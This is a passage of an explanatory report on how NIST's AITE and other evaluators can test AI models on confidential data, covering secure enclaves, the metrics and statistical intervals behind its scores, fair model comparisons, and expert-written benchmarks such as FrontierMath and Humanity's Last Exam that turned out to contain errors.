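With MedPerf, the hospital receives the model, runs it on its own computers, and shares only the results. This removes the risks of transferring the data and storing them elsewhere. It may also avoid some of the legal problems of sending patient records to a government agency.

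The hospital has to do more of the work. It needs suitable computers and someone who can install each model, and it has to stop the incoming software from sending data out. If several hospitals take part, they need to prepare their scans the same way, or the comparison may partly reflect differences in preparation. A laboratory that joined AITE to avoid building test software would gain little from this arrangement.

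It also shifts the risk to the developer, which now has to trust the hospital with its model. Developers of small, specialised medical models may accept that, but the makers of the largest models are less likely to. Trask and colleagues report that MedPerf has begun to address this concern by testing encrypted medical imaging models inside a Google Cloud enclave.

### How a secure enclave works

An enclave lets a custodian and a developer run a test together without showing each other their material. Trask and colleagues call this a double-blind evaluation, in which the developer doesn't see the questions and the evaluator doesn't see the weights. The method has to stop the computer's owner from reading what is on it (privacy) and from secretly running a different program and returning false results (what they call veracity).

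Both depend on keys in the hardware. The manufacturer builds unique secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a private key for signing messages. Anyone can check a signature with the matching public key, and the manufacturer publishes certificates confirming which public keys belong to genuine chips. For privacy, the chip creates a different, temporary key each time an enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk.

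To let users verify what software it is running, the enclave produces a signed report called an attestation. As each layer of software loads, from the start-up code to the test program, the layer before it computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs the list of hashes with its key. To check the report, a user first sends the enclave a random number, which must appear in the report to prove that the report is new. The report also contains a public key that the enclave has just created. The user sets up an encrypted connection with this key, which ensures that the data will go to the enclave described in the report and not to another machine that has copied the report.

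The custodian needs to know which software a fingerprint belongs to. The method therefore requires reproducible builds, meaning that anyone who compiles the published source code must get the same program, bit for bit, and hence the same fingerprint. The custodian can compile the code itself or ask an auditor it trusts to do so. It shares its images only if the fingerprints match, because it then knows which code will handle them.

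The code still needs a safety check, because an enclave could run a genuine program that sends every image to the developer. The operating system therefore has remote login, keyboard and screen switched off, and the other software must have no unapproved way to send data out. Ideally, both sides would read all the code, but a developer may not want to reveal how its model works, and an evaluator may want to hide part of its scoring method.

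Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out the sensitive parts of its code, provided those parts use only operations from an approved list. The list can include safe operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, but not opening a network connection. A program checks that the hidden code follows this rule, so the other side can be fairly confident that the code won't send anything out, even without knowing exactly what it calculates.

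With PySyft, the open-source software used in the trials, a test goes through these steps:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree to work together, and one of them rents the enclave. That party can turn it off but has no other special powers.
2. Each side asks the enclave for its signed report and checks it.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, each side can provide a mock version of its model or benchmark for the other to practise with.
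4. The developer uploads its weights and code, and the evaluator uploads its questions and code. Either can black out parts of the code.
5. Each side reviews what the other has submitted. The enclave runs the code only after both approve it.
6. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to one side or both, as they have agreed. They then shut it down.

If only the custodian of a secret dataset receives the result, the developer has no ordinary way of getting information out of the test. In the basic design, the enclave releases only aggregate measurements, such as an average score, which also protects the model. But a custodian that sees only an average can't look for wrong labels or find out why a model failed. For that, it may need the individual answers, and the developer would have to approve code that releases them.

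### The trials with Gemini

The trial with Singapore's AI safety institute used this method. In a second trial of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Trask and colleagues worked with MLCommons and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that wants independent audits of AI. They used prompts from AILuminate's reserve set, which no model had processed. The prompts were designed to elicit harmful answers about subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm.

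In the AILuminate trial, the enclave ran on a rented Google Cloud machine with one NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the prompts and answers afterwards, and had its staff judge the answers. It therefore received the answers themselves rather than only an average score, which makes sense because an answer about self-harm is harder to grade automatically than a yes-or-no answer.

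The trials showed that a company and an outside evaluator could complete such a test with a commercial model. They offer little evidence about accuracy or the computing required, since Trask and colleagues give no scores, running times or number of prompts. Their figure of less than 5% extra computing comes from an earlier NVIDIA article, not from the trials. They say that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing does, but don't give the hours, which could be the most important number for a custodian deciding whether to use an enclave.

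The set-up also fell short of the full design in three ways. First, Google's model used proprietary software that the team couldn't replace without a large engineering effort, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect all the code or confine the hidden parts to approved operations. Second, the source code of Google's enclave operating system is open, but outsiders couldn't reproduce the exact build because that requires private signing keys. Third, Google's own services signed and checked the attestation report.

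These exceptions matter more because Google, which provided the cloud, belonged to the same group as the model's developer, from whom the evaluators wanted to hide their prompts. An enclave is supposed to protect its users from the cloud company, provided that the company doesn't collude with the chip maker. Nothing suggests that Google looked at the prompts, but evaluators had to trust it in several places where the full design would have let them check. A government custodian could ask to use a different company's cloud and an independent attestation service.

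It isn't clear how soon the method will work for the largest models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was small enough to fit on one processor. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 H100 processors, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, just to hold its weights. The enclave would have to cover all of these processors and the connections between them. Trask and colleagues name this as their next step.

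### What an enclave can't prove

Even a complete version of the design would require some trust, because the lowest layers of software in the chip are secret and nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues argue that this problem is limited because all users of a chip get the same software, so a cloud company can't alter it to target one customer, and because a user can refuse to work with an outdated version.

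The keys are a more serious weakness, because anyone who obtained a chip's signing key could forge its reports. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used an inexpensive device attached to a server's memory to extract keys from Intel's and AMD's enclaves, sometimes including the keys used for attestation. The attack needs physical access to the machine, which most criminals wouldn't have but the company that owns the data centre would. Trask and colleagues' claim that a cloud company couldn't recover the data even by inspecting the memory now looks too confident.

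An enclave also can't show that the developer supplied the same model that it sells. Attestation can confirm that nobody swapped the software after both sides approved it, but the weights are secret, so a developer could upload a version tuned for the subject. To check, the custodian could send questions that it doesn't mind revealing to both the enclave and the public service, then compare the answers. Matching answers would suggest that the models are the same but wouldn't prove it.

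Still, breaking into an enclave is much harder than keeping a log file. A developer receives the questions automatically through an ordinary API and has to take care not to retain them. To get them out of an enclave, it would have to defeat the hardware or sneak harmful code past a reviewer. If the legal work and code review become routine, enclaves will probably be the best way to test closed models on data that must stay secret for years.

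NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), released on 27 March, announces a research agreement with OpenMined, the nonprofit that develops PySyft. The two plan to use PySyft to study ways to test AI when the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential. NIST expects the findings to inform voluntary standards and ways of measuring AI's effect on productivity. The announcement doesn't mention AITE, which a different part of NIST runs, so a data provider shouldn't assume that its images will go into an enclave.

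### Which arrangement AITE uses

NIST has not publicly said how AITE will test proprietary models. The published results don't show how, because the only model listed is open-source and NIST could have run it on its own machines. The three test specifications describe the model's inputs and outputs, but not whose computer it runs on.

Some of NIST's wording suggests that developers will hand over their models. In its road map, NIST says that developers "submit" models, which wait in a queue, and describes AITE as a sequestered environment. NIST also promises to protect models as controlled unclassified information, which would make most sense if it held copies of them.

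Other evidence suggests that models may run as hosted services. NIST's agreement for ARIA provides for testing chatbots on companies' own servers. NIST also accepts any model that can "adhere to the API", which could equally mean a web service or a standard set of commands for software running at NIST.

The text challenge may be the best guide to AITE, because NIST combines both arrangements there. NIST normally cuts off network access, but it makes an exception for some systems that depend on large commercial models. These systems may contact only services NIST has approved, such as GPT and Claude on Microsoft's cloud or Gemini on Google's, using passwords NIST supplies when the test starts. The restriction stops the submitted program from sending data anywhere else, but the approved services still receive the text. If AITE works the same way, the secrecy of its test data will depend partly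 on those companies' data retention terms.

NIST promises data providers measurements of "top models" and says it will keep test data out of every model's training. It can fully control whether the data is used for training only if the models run on its own machines or in a well-designed enclave. If it uses hosted services, it has to trust the companies not to train on the data, but excluding those services may leave the leaderboard without the models that contributors most want to compare.

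A laboratory can ask that the agreement's clause on hosted models name each host and state how long it will keep the images and whether the model will have internet access. The laboratory can also ask to approve each hosted model separately, since a company's terms may change between releases.

If NIST wants to use hosted services and the laboratory is worried about leaks, they could divide the dataset. Suppose it has 3,000 independent images. NIST could run open-weight models on all of them on its own computers, and send a random 600 to the hosted services. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error on those 600 would be about ±3.2 percentage points, compared with ±1.4 for the full set. That is enough to distinguish a good model from a poor one, but not two that are nearly equal. To compare open and closed models fairly, NIST would use their scores on the same 600 images. If a provider later trained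 on those images, the other 2,400 would still be secret.

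## Scoring the models and reading the comparison

The custodian turns each model's thousands of answers into a score. NIST uses a different formula for each of AITE's three launch tests, and a lower score is better in all of them. A reader can't tell from the number alone whether 0.27 is good. The simplest comparison is with an *uninformed baseline*, the score obtained without looking at the data, for example by always giving the same answer.

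The only scores that NIST has posted are for Example Model 1, the open-source model from autumn 2025.

| Test | Metric | Example Model 1 (95% interval) | Uninformed baseline |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Quantum dots | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24–0.30) | 0.222 or lower |
| Genomics | Average error rate | 0.5606 (0.5492–0.5721) | 0.5 |
| Public safety | Detection cost | 0.0688 (0.0309–0.104) | 1, by the printed formula |

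The model did worse than an uninformed answer on the first two tests. It seems to have done extremely well on the third, but that depends on how NIST calculated the cost. These scores cover only one model, so they can't show how models compare, and newer models may do much better. Interpreting them is still useful practice, because a data provider will have to ask the same questions about its own results.

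### Squared error in the quantum test

For each image patch, the model gives three probabilities, one for each state of the device. NIST's *Quantum Dot Control* (2026) defines the score as

C = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − yᵢⱼ)² / 3

n is the number of patches, pᵢⱼ is the model's probability for state j in patch i, and yᵢⱼ is the matching number in the reference label. Suppose the label is 1 for a double dot and 0 for the other two states. A model that assigns 0.7 to the double dot and 0.2 and 0.1 to the other states has an error of (0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01) / 3, or about 0.047. A model that assigns a probability of 1 to a wrong state has an error of about 0.667, the highest possible for a valid set of probabilities.

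Answering one third for every state gives an error of 0.222 on a patch like this, and less if the label is mixed. The best constant answer is the average of all the labels. If 60% of the patches showed a double dot and 20% showed each of the other two states, always answering 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 would give an error of 0.187. NIST doesn't publish the mix, so outsiders know only that the error of the best constant answer is 0.222 or lower. Example Model 1's whole interval is above 0.222.

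The model may still have learned something from the images. If the labels were all-or-nothing and the model always put 100% on one state, an error of 0.27 would mean it picked the right state in about 60% of the patches, compared with a third for random guessing. The same picks would have given an error of about 0.19 if the model had put 60% on its choice and 20% on each alternative. Squared error penalizes overconfidence heavily, which is reasonable if an automatic tuning program will act on the probabilities, but less relevant if an engineer only wants to know the most likely state.

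A laboratory that gets a score like this should ask for a table of the model's top choices against the labels. The specification lists the states in two different orders, so the laboratory can also ask NIST to rescore the answers with the first and third numbers swapped. If the error falls sharply, the model and the labels probably used different orders.

Wrong labels also distort scores more under this metric. A model that is certain and correct gets an error of 0.667 on each patch with a completely wrong label, so if 3% of the labels were wrong in this way, a perfect model would still have an error of 0.02. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the same problem in a customer-service benchmark. When the researchers removed tasks with known grading errors, nearly all the AI systems they tested looked better at judging their own chances of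 success.

### Two error rates in the genomics test

In the genomics test, the model judges whether every variant on a list is correct. NIST counts a miss when the model accepts a list that contains a mistake, and a false alarm when it rejects a list that is entirely correct. The score is the average of the two rates:

C = (P_miss + P_false alarm) / 2

Always answering "all correct" misses every faulty list and raises no false alarms, so it scores (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. Always answering "some incorrect" also scores 0.5, and tossing a coin scores 0.5 on average. The share of faulty lists in the test set doesn't affect this baseline, but it would affect a baseline for plain accuracy. If 9,000 of the 10,000 lists were correct, a model could reach 90% accuracy by accepting every list.

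Example Model 1's score of 0.5606 is about ten standard errors above 0.5, the score expected from guessing, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation. Difficult images don't explain it either, because they should push a model towards guessing. Reversing every answer would improve the score to 0.4394, so the model's answers contain some information about the lists, but in the wrong direction.

This could have happened in several ordinary ways. The model may have misunderstood the question or consistently misread some feature of the images. The scoring program may have swapped the two labels. Or the model may have given many answers that the program couldn't read. If NIST counted those as errors, a model that guessed on 88% of the trials and gave unreadable answers on the other 12% would score 0.56. NIST doesn't explain how it treats unreadable answers. Someone could probably find the cause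 in an afternoon by reading 50 of the model's answers next to the images.

The average also doesn't show which kind of mistake the model makes more often. The two rates must add up to about 112%, so each could be anywhere from about 12% to 100%. A laboratory that uses a model to screen lists before an expert sees them may tolerate many false alarms but very few misses. It needs both rates, and NIST posts only their average.

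### The cost formula in the public safety test

The third metric gives the two mistakes different weights. A miss is an event that the model fails to report, and a false alarm is a report when nothing has happened. NIST first calculates a raw cost:

C_raw = C_miss × P_event × P_miss + C_FA × (1 − P_event) × P_FA

P_miss and P_FA are the model's miss and false alarm rates. The other values are fixed in advance. The penalty is 1 for a miss and 20 for a false alarm, and P_event, the assumed share of events in the setting where the model would be used, is 1%. The share of events in the test can be different.

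NIST then divides the raw cost by the lowest cost possible without looking at the images. Never reporting an event costs 1 × 0.01 = 0.01, and always reporting one costs 20 × 0.99 = 19.8, so the divisor is 0.01. The final score is

C_norm = P_miss + β × P_FA, where β = (C_FA / C_miss) × (1 − P_event) / P_event

With the printed values, β = 20 × 99 = 1,980. A model that never reports anything scores 1. The test has 3,000 trials, so even if almost none of them contained an event, one false alarm would add at least 1,980 / 3,000 = 0.66 to the score. Example Model 1's posted score is 0.0688, so either it raised no false alarms or NIST's calculation differed from the printed formula.

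Reversing the two costs would make a miss 20 times as costly as a false alarm and reduce β to 99 / 20 = 4.95. Another possibility is that NIST posted the raw cost without dividing it. The same 0.0688 would then describe very different models:

| Calculation | Score for never reporting an event | What 0.0688 would mean |
|---|---:|---|
| Printed costs, divided (β = 1,980) | 1 | No false alarms, 6.9% of events missed |
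| Reversed costs, divided (β = 4.95) | 1 | At most 1.4% false alarms and 6.9% missed |
| Printed costs, raw | 0.01 | About 0.3% false alarms, any share missed |
| Reversed costs, raw | 0.2 | At most 6.9% false alarms and 34% missed |

In the third case, the model would have done almost seven times worse than a program that never reports anything. In the other three, it would have beaten that program easily.

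The published material doesn't show which calculation NIST used. A model with no false alarms is possible, and the specification gives the same 1-to-20 ratio in both its text and its table of parameters, so the ratio isn't a slip in one place. But many people would expect a missed emergency to count for more than a false alarm that a dispatcher can quickly dismiss. Part of the specification also refers to matching a "target individual", wording that seems to come from a test for recognising people. NIST lists the model as submitted on 1 May 2026, four weeks before the date on the specification, so NIST may have scored it with an earlier version of the formula.

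The choice of costs could reverse a ranking. Suppose model A misses 2% of events and raises 3 false alarms in 2,700 trials without an event, while model B misses 60% of events and raises none. With the printed costs, A scores 2.22 and B scores 0.60, so B wins because lower is better. With the costs reversed, A scores about 0.03 and B still scores 0.60, so A wins.

A data provider with a weighted metric can run this check in a few minutes. It needs the number of trials with an event, trials without one, misses and false alarms. If it can't reproduce the posted score from those counts and the printed formula, it should ask the custodian to correct the score, the counts or the formula. Before the test starts, it can also calculate the score of an imaginary model with a single false alarm and ask a specialist whether the penalty looks sensible.

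### What the intervals measure

NIST calculates its intervals with the bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979. For the quantum test, a program draws 641 patches at random from the 641 in the test, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some patches come up several times and others not at all. The program calculates the model's score on this new set and repeats the process, typically thousands of times. In the simplest version, the middle 95% of the resulting scores form the interval. The specifications don't give the number of repetitions or the version used. If several patches come from one scan, the interval will be too narrow unless the program redraws whole scans.

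The bootstrap can't account for mistakes that never occurred in the test. If Example Model 1 raised no false alarms, no redrawn set contains one, and the interval reflects only the misses. But after 3,000 harmless trials without a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. With β at 1,980, that alone would add 1.98 to the cost. Under the printed formula, the posted upper limit of 0.104 would therefore be a badly misleading guide to how the model might do on new videos. An exact calculation for rare errors would be safer than the bootstrap here.

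Uncertainty also depends on what the score is meant to describe. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which introduces the February 2026 guidance document AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the test's fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider population of similar questions.

In both cases, the model may answer the same question differently on another day. Generalized accuracy has a second source of uncertainty, because another set of questions might have been easier or harder. If a custodian puts n questions to a model K times each, the squared standard errors are

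benchmark accuracy: W / (nK)

generalized accuracy: B / n + W / (nK)

W is the average variance across repeated answers to the same question, and B is the variance across questions in the model's chance of being right.

For example, suppose a model reads 641 images. It is always right on 70% of them, always wrong on 15%, and right half the time on the rest. Its average accuracy is 77.5%, and the formulas give these margins of error:

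| Times each image is shown | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | ±1.5 points | ±3.2 points |
| 5 | ±0.7 points | ±2.9 points |

Repeating the test on these 641 images more than halves the uncertainty about accuracy on them, but barely reduces the uncertainty about accuracy on next year's images. For that, the laboratory needs more images. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so model A may be better on the test without being shown to be better for the laboratory's future work. AITE's bootstrap resamples the images, so its intervals are closer to intervals for generalized accuracy, provided the images are a fair sample, but NIST doesn't name the quantity it is estimating.

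AI 800-3 also recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a statistical method common in other fields. In its simplest form, it estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question:

log(P / (1 − P)) = ability − difficulty

P is the chance of a correct answer. The method assumes that the difficulties follow a particular distribution, usually a bell curve. NIST applied it to 22 leading models on three public benchmarks. Its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to the plain averages, with narrower intervals. This gain in precision depends on the assumptions being roughly right. AITE's leaderboard has one model, which gives the method little data to fit. The method would be more useful with ten or twenty models.

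A data provider might care more about the difficulty estimates than about the narrower intervals, because the estimates can help identify faulty questions, as NIST points out.

The method can also distinguish repeated failures on particular questions from erratic ones. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. The models' success varied more from question to question on the tables, while they were more likely to change their answers to the logic questions when asked again. If a model's failures fall in a recognisable group of images, a laboratory can send those images to a person. If the failures are erratic, it might ask the model several times and take the most common answer.

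AITE's counts don't allow this analysis. NIST lists 641 trials for the 641 quantum images, which means one answer to each.

### Giving every model the same chance

NIST's draft guidance on running such tests, AI 800-2, covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and took comments from 30 January to 31 March 2026. The January draft was still the latest version in early December.

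*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a July document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the draft. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States. The document separates how an evaluator scores answers from how the evaluator obtains them. Scoring should always be the same for every model, but whether the prompts and settings should also be the same depends on the purpose of the test.

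Testing every model with the same prompt shows which one works best with that prompt. This suits a laboratory that plans to keep one prompt in its software and swap models. But the wording may suit one model better than another, as the labelled examples in QCalEval's prompts did. A laboratory that would adapt its prompt to whichever model it bought should compare the models with adapted prompts, after spending about the same effort on each.

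Adapting prompts requires images that are not in the final test. As a starting point, the network suggests using 2 to 5 items for first experiments, 70–80% of the data for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the reported score. That split would leave only 128 to 192 patches for scoring in AITE's quantum test. The network adds that the number of tuning items matters more than the percentage, so a data provider could set aside perhaps 100 extra images for tuning and keep the test intact. NIST doesn't say how it chose the wording of its prompts.

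Settings can matter as much as the prompt. Many models let the user choose how much reasoning they do before answering. More reasoning usually improves the answers but costs more. Giving every model the "high" setting may be unfair, because each developer decides what "high" means. The custodian could report the cost per image next to each score, or test each model at two reasoning levels. If one model is allowed to use a program to crop and enlarge an image, the others need the same tool.

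The company hosting the model can also affect the result. It may limit how much text or how many images the model can take in at once, or store the model's weights less precisely to save memory. A laboratory that picks a model from the leaderboard and then buys it from a cheaper host may get worse answers. The International Network advises evaluators to record the host, the model version, the settings and the exact version of the test software. It also suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores, which can reveal a faulty installation. A custodian can make this comparison on a public benchmark before using any secret images.

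NIST tests models in the order they arrive, so it may test two competing models months apart. In the meantime, the custodian may update its software or change how it reads answers. To check whether such changes affect scores, it could keep one open-weight model on its own computers and rerun it with each new round. If that model's score changed by more than chance would explain, the test itself would probably have changed, and the older scores would no longer be comparable with new ones.

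The custodian also needs a rule for refusals. If it drops the trials that a model refuses, each model is scored on a different set of images, and a model that refuses the hard ones may score better as a result. If the custodian counts refusals as errors, the score combines skill with how often the model answers. A data provider can use information about both, so the custodian should publish the refusal rate and apply the same scoring rule to all models.

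### Deciding whether one model beats another

Leaderboards usually show an interval for each model, and readers tend to treat two models as tied if their intervals overlap. They can miss real differences this way, because the models answered the same questions. When both models succeed on the easy images and fail on the hard ones, those images contribute nothing to the difference between their scores.

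A better method compares the models image by image. Suppose two models answer 3,000 independent yes-or-no trials as follows:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| A right | 2,370 | 150 |
| A wrong | 90 | 390 |

Model A is right 84% of the time and model B 82%. Their separate 95% intervals, about 82.7–85.3% and 80.6–83.4%, overlap. The paired comparison uses a difference d for each trial, which is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. Only A is right on 150 of the 3,000 trials and only B on 90, so the average of d is (150 − 90) / 3,000, or 2 percentage points. Its standard error is the standard deviation of d divided by √3,000, which gives a 95% interval of about 1.0 to 3.0 points. This interval excludes zero, so A is clearly ahead on this task.

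NVIDIA's software for comparing models uses this approach, matching results by problem and by repetition. Its documentation warns that a new model can improve on some problems, get worse on others, and end up with the same average score. A laboratory considering replacing a model needs to know about those changes, particularly if the new mistakes are on its most important images.

For AITE's more complex metrics, the custodian can use a paired bootstrap: resample the images with replacement, score both models on that same sample, record the difference, and repeat. Outsiders can't do this with the information NIST plans to display, because they need each model's result on every trial. NIST could publish the paired differences without revealing any images, or give the data provider a file listing each model's results by trial number.

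Comparing more models also raises the chance of a false finding. Ten models make 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false positive, two or three pairs would appear to differ, on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each pair must meet a threshold of about 0.11%. The difference between A and B in the example passes, because the probability of it arising by chance is about 0.01%. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives a probability of about 4%, which would fail.

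A laboratory can reduce the problem by deciding beforehand which comparisons it needs. If it already uses one model and only wants to know whether any of nine others is better, it has nine comparisons to make, each with a threshold of about 0.56%.

The top score is also likely to be a little too high, because the leading model probably did well partly by chance. To correct for this, the laboratory can choose the winner on one half of the images and take its score from the other half. Chance can affect the ranking even more if developers may submit many versions of a model.

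AITE's three scores shouldn't be averaged into an overall rank. They have different scales, and with the printed formula a single false alarm in the public safety test would far outweigh the other two scores. If NIST later combines results from many tests, it will need an uncertainty interval for the combined score. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, 2025) demonstrates methods for this on a collection of image tasks.

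### From a test score to everyday use

In a discussion of open problems in AI measurement, NIST observes that claims about a model's abilities often go beyond what the benchmark measured. A high score on the public safety test would show that a model can judge three stills from mostly distant, scripted videos, which is a narrower ability than "recognising emergencies". NIST picked the frames to span each event. A live camera system wouldn't know when an event began, so another program would have to choose the frames, and its mistakes would add to the model's.

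The value of an alarm also depends on how rare events are. A model that misses 2% of events and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless sets of frames would score about 0.07 with the costs reversed, close to the posted result. If 1% of the sets show an event, 10,000 sets produce 98 real alarms and 99 false ones. If only one set in 10,000 shows an event, the model raises about 100 false alarms for each real one. The error rates are the same in both cases, but dispatchers in the second case would probably soon stop checking the alarms. A laboratory can repeat this calculation with the event rate in its own work if it has the model's two error rates.

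A single run can't show whether a model behaves consistently. The Princeton University researchers tested 14 models from three companies as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, and ran each task five times. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, while an overall measure of reliability improved only slightly. They call the findings preliminary, today's models are much stronger, and reading one image is simpler than the tasks they used. Still, they advise that a model that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to assist a person but unfit to work alone, and that applies here too.

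A model's score also doesn't show how well a person will work with it. A genome curator might catch most of the model's mistakes, or might trust it too much and overlook errors they would have noticed alone. Finding out requires a study in which some people work with the model and others work without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a separate draft on measuring how much people gain from using a model, which NIST opened for comment in November 2026. "SI" stands for super intelligence.

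NIST hasn't posted scores for human experts or existing specialised software on AITE's tests, so readers can't tell whether the best general-purpose model would improve on what laboratories already use. A data provider can supply some of these scores by having two experts who didn't make the labels assess 200 of the images, giving answers in the same format as the models. It can also run its current software on the full set of images. If that software has an error of 0.05 and the best new model has 0.08, the provider has little reason to switch, whatever the model's rank.

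NIST expects that some wider conclusions may become possible once AITE has many datasets and tasks. Until then, a laboratory that likes a model's score could run the model alongside its normal work for a few weeks, without acting on the answers, and have an expert check a random sample of them. The images in this trial will come from the laboratory's current instruments and include blurred and unusual ones that the test may have left out.

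## Checking a test that outsiders cannot see

Almost nobody outside NIST can look at AITE's images and check the answers, as anyone can with a public benchmark. The secrecy that keeps the images out of training data also hides wrong labels, ambiguous questions and any choice of data that favours one company's model. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) warns that a private benchmark leaves one organisation in control of access, updates and scoring, so outsiders can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or a favourable selection of items. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) adds that researchers who can't see the tasks have trouble working out why a score has changed.

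A custodian can let a few trusted people inspect the data and then publish their findings. How much inspection a test needs depends on how often experts make mistakes, which is more often than most leaderboard readers would guess.

### Errors in benchmarks written by experts

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research group Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. The first version had 350 problems, 300 in the main set and 50 harder ones in "Tier 4". In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check the flags.

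Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives a higher final figure of 42%. In June the group corrected 123 problems in the main set and 12 in Tier 4, and removed another 12. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". Scores rose for all models after the corrections, but the ranking stayed similar. If models could not earn points on the flawed problems, a perfect model would have scored 58% on the old version.

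These errors remained for about a year and a half after the benchmark's launch, probably in part because the problems were secret and few mathematicians could read them. But errors can persist in published problems too. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, one of the ten public problems in a set dated February 2025 was misworded until January 2026. Several models had been giving the right answer to the question as printed.

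Outsiders could audit *Humanity's Last Exam* because its 2,500 questions are public. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, examined the 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how FutureHouse used one of its agents together with independent specialists. Published research supported about half of the official answers and contradicted about 30%, and the remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation. The forum post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* quotes FutureHouse's own figure for contradicted answers, 29% plus or minus 3.7 points. The benchmark's makers then checked a health-focused subset themselves and found that experts disagreed with 18% of the answers, or 25% under a different way of counting disagreement.

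A benchmark that accepts only questions leading models have failed, as this one did, also collects questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 5% of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong key, and models solve 80% of the sound ones. The models fail 190 of the 950 sound questions and appear to fail all 50 with a wrong key, so 21% of the 240 accepted questions have a wrong key. Careful review could remove many of these, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully. A laboratory that fills its test with images its current software misreads will likewise collect images that the laboratory itself labelled wrongly.

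The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered all 2,500 questions. Subject specialists judged each question and answer, several leading models made eight attempts at it, and in-house experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two outside teams independently proposed repairs for the faulty ones, which led to 1,143 corrected questions and left 689 unresolved. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the corrected benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong.

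Ten of the team's 19 kinds of defect concern the written solution, which scoring doesn't use, so the 1,143 repairs don't mean 1,143 wrong answers. Some of the rise in scores may also come from the method. A search that uses disagreements between models and the answer key will find errors that lower models' scores, but can miss those where the models make the same mistake as the key. The team works for Alibaba, some of them in the group that develops its Qwen models. The corrections are public, so rivals can check whether any favour Qwen, but they would have to trust a model developer's corrections to a secret test.

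AITE's error rates may be much lower than these, since checking whether a list of variants is correct is a narrower task than writing research mathematics. We can't tell from the published specifications, because NIST reports that experts checked the labels but doesn't report how many mistakes they found.

### Who paid for FrontierMath, and who could see it

The investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot of FrontierMath, and OpenAI then commissioned the benchmark's 300 core problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns these problems and can see all the questions and all but 50 of the solutions. The agreement required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before naming the company publicly. Epoch asked before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but didn't receive permission until shortly before OpenAI launched its o3 model.

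OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and reported that the model solved 25.2% of the problems, compared with no more than 2% for earlier models. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that, on the same day, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its "support" in a footnote to the fifth version of Epoch's paper. Epoch did not yet disclose that OpenAI owned the problems and had the answers.

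In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that the contributing mathematicians hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reports that Besiroglu confirmed OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, and said the company had agreed verbally not to train on them. *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) quotes him as writing that Epoch should have made openness with contributors a non-negotiable part of the deal. Epoch AI later acknowledged that the agreement had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but it hadn't told them systematically.

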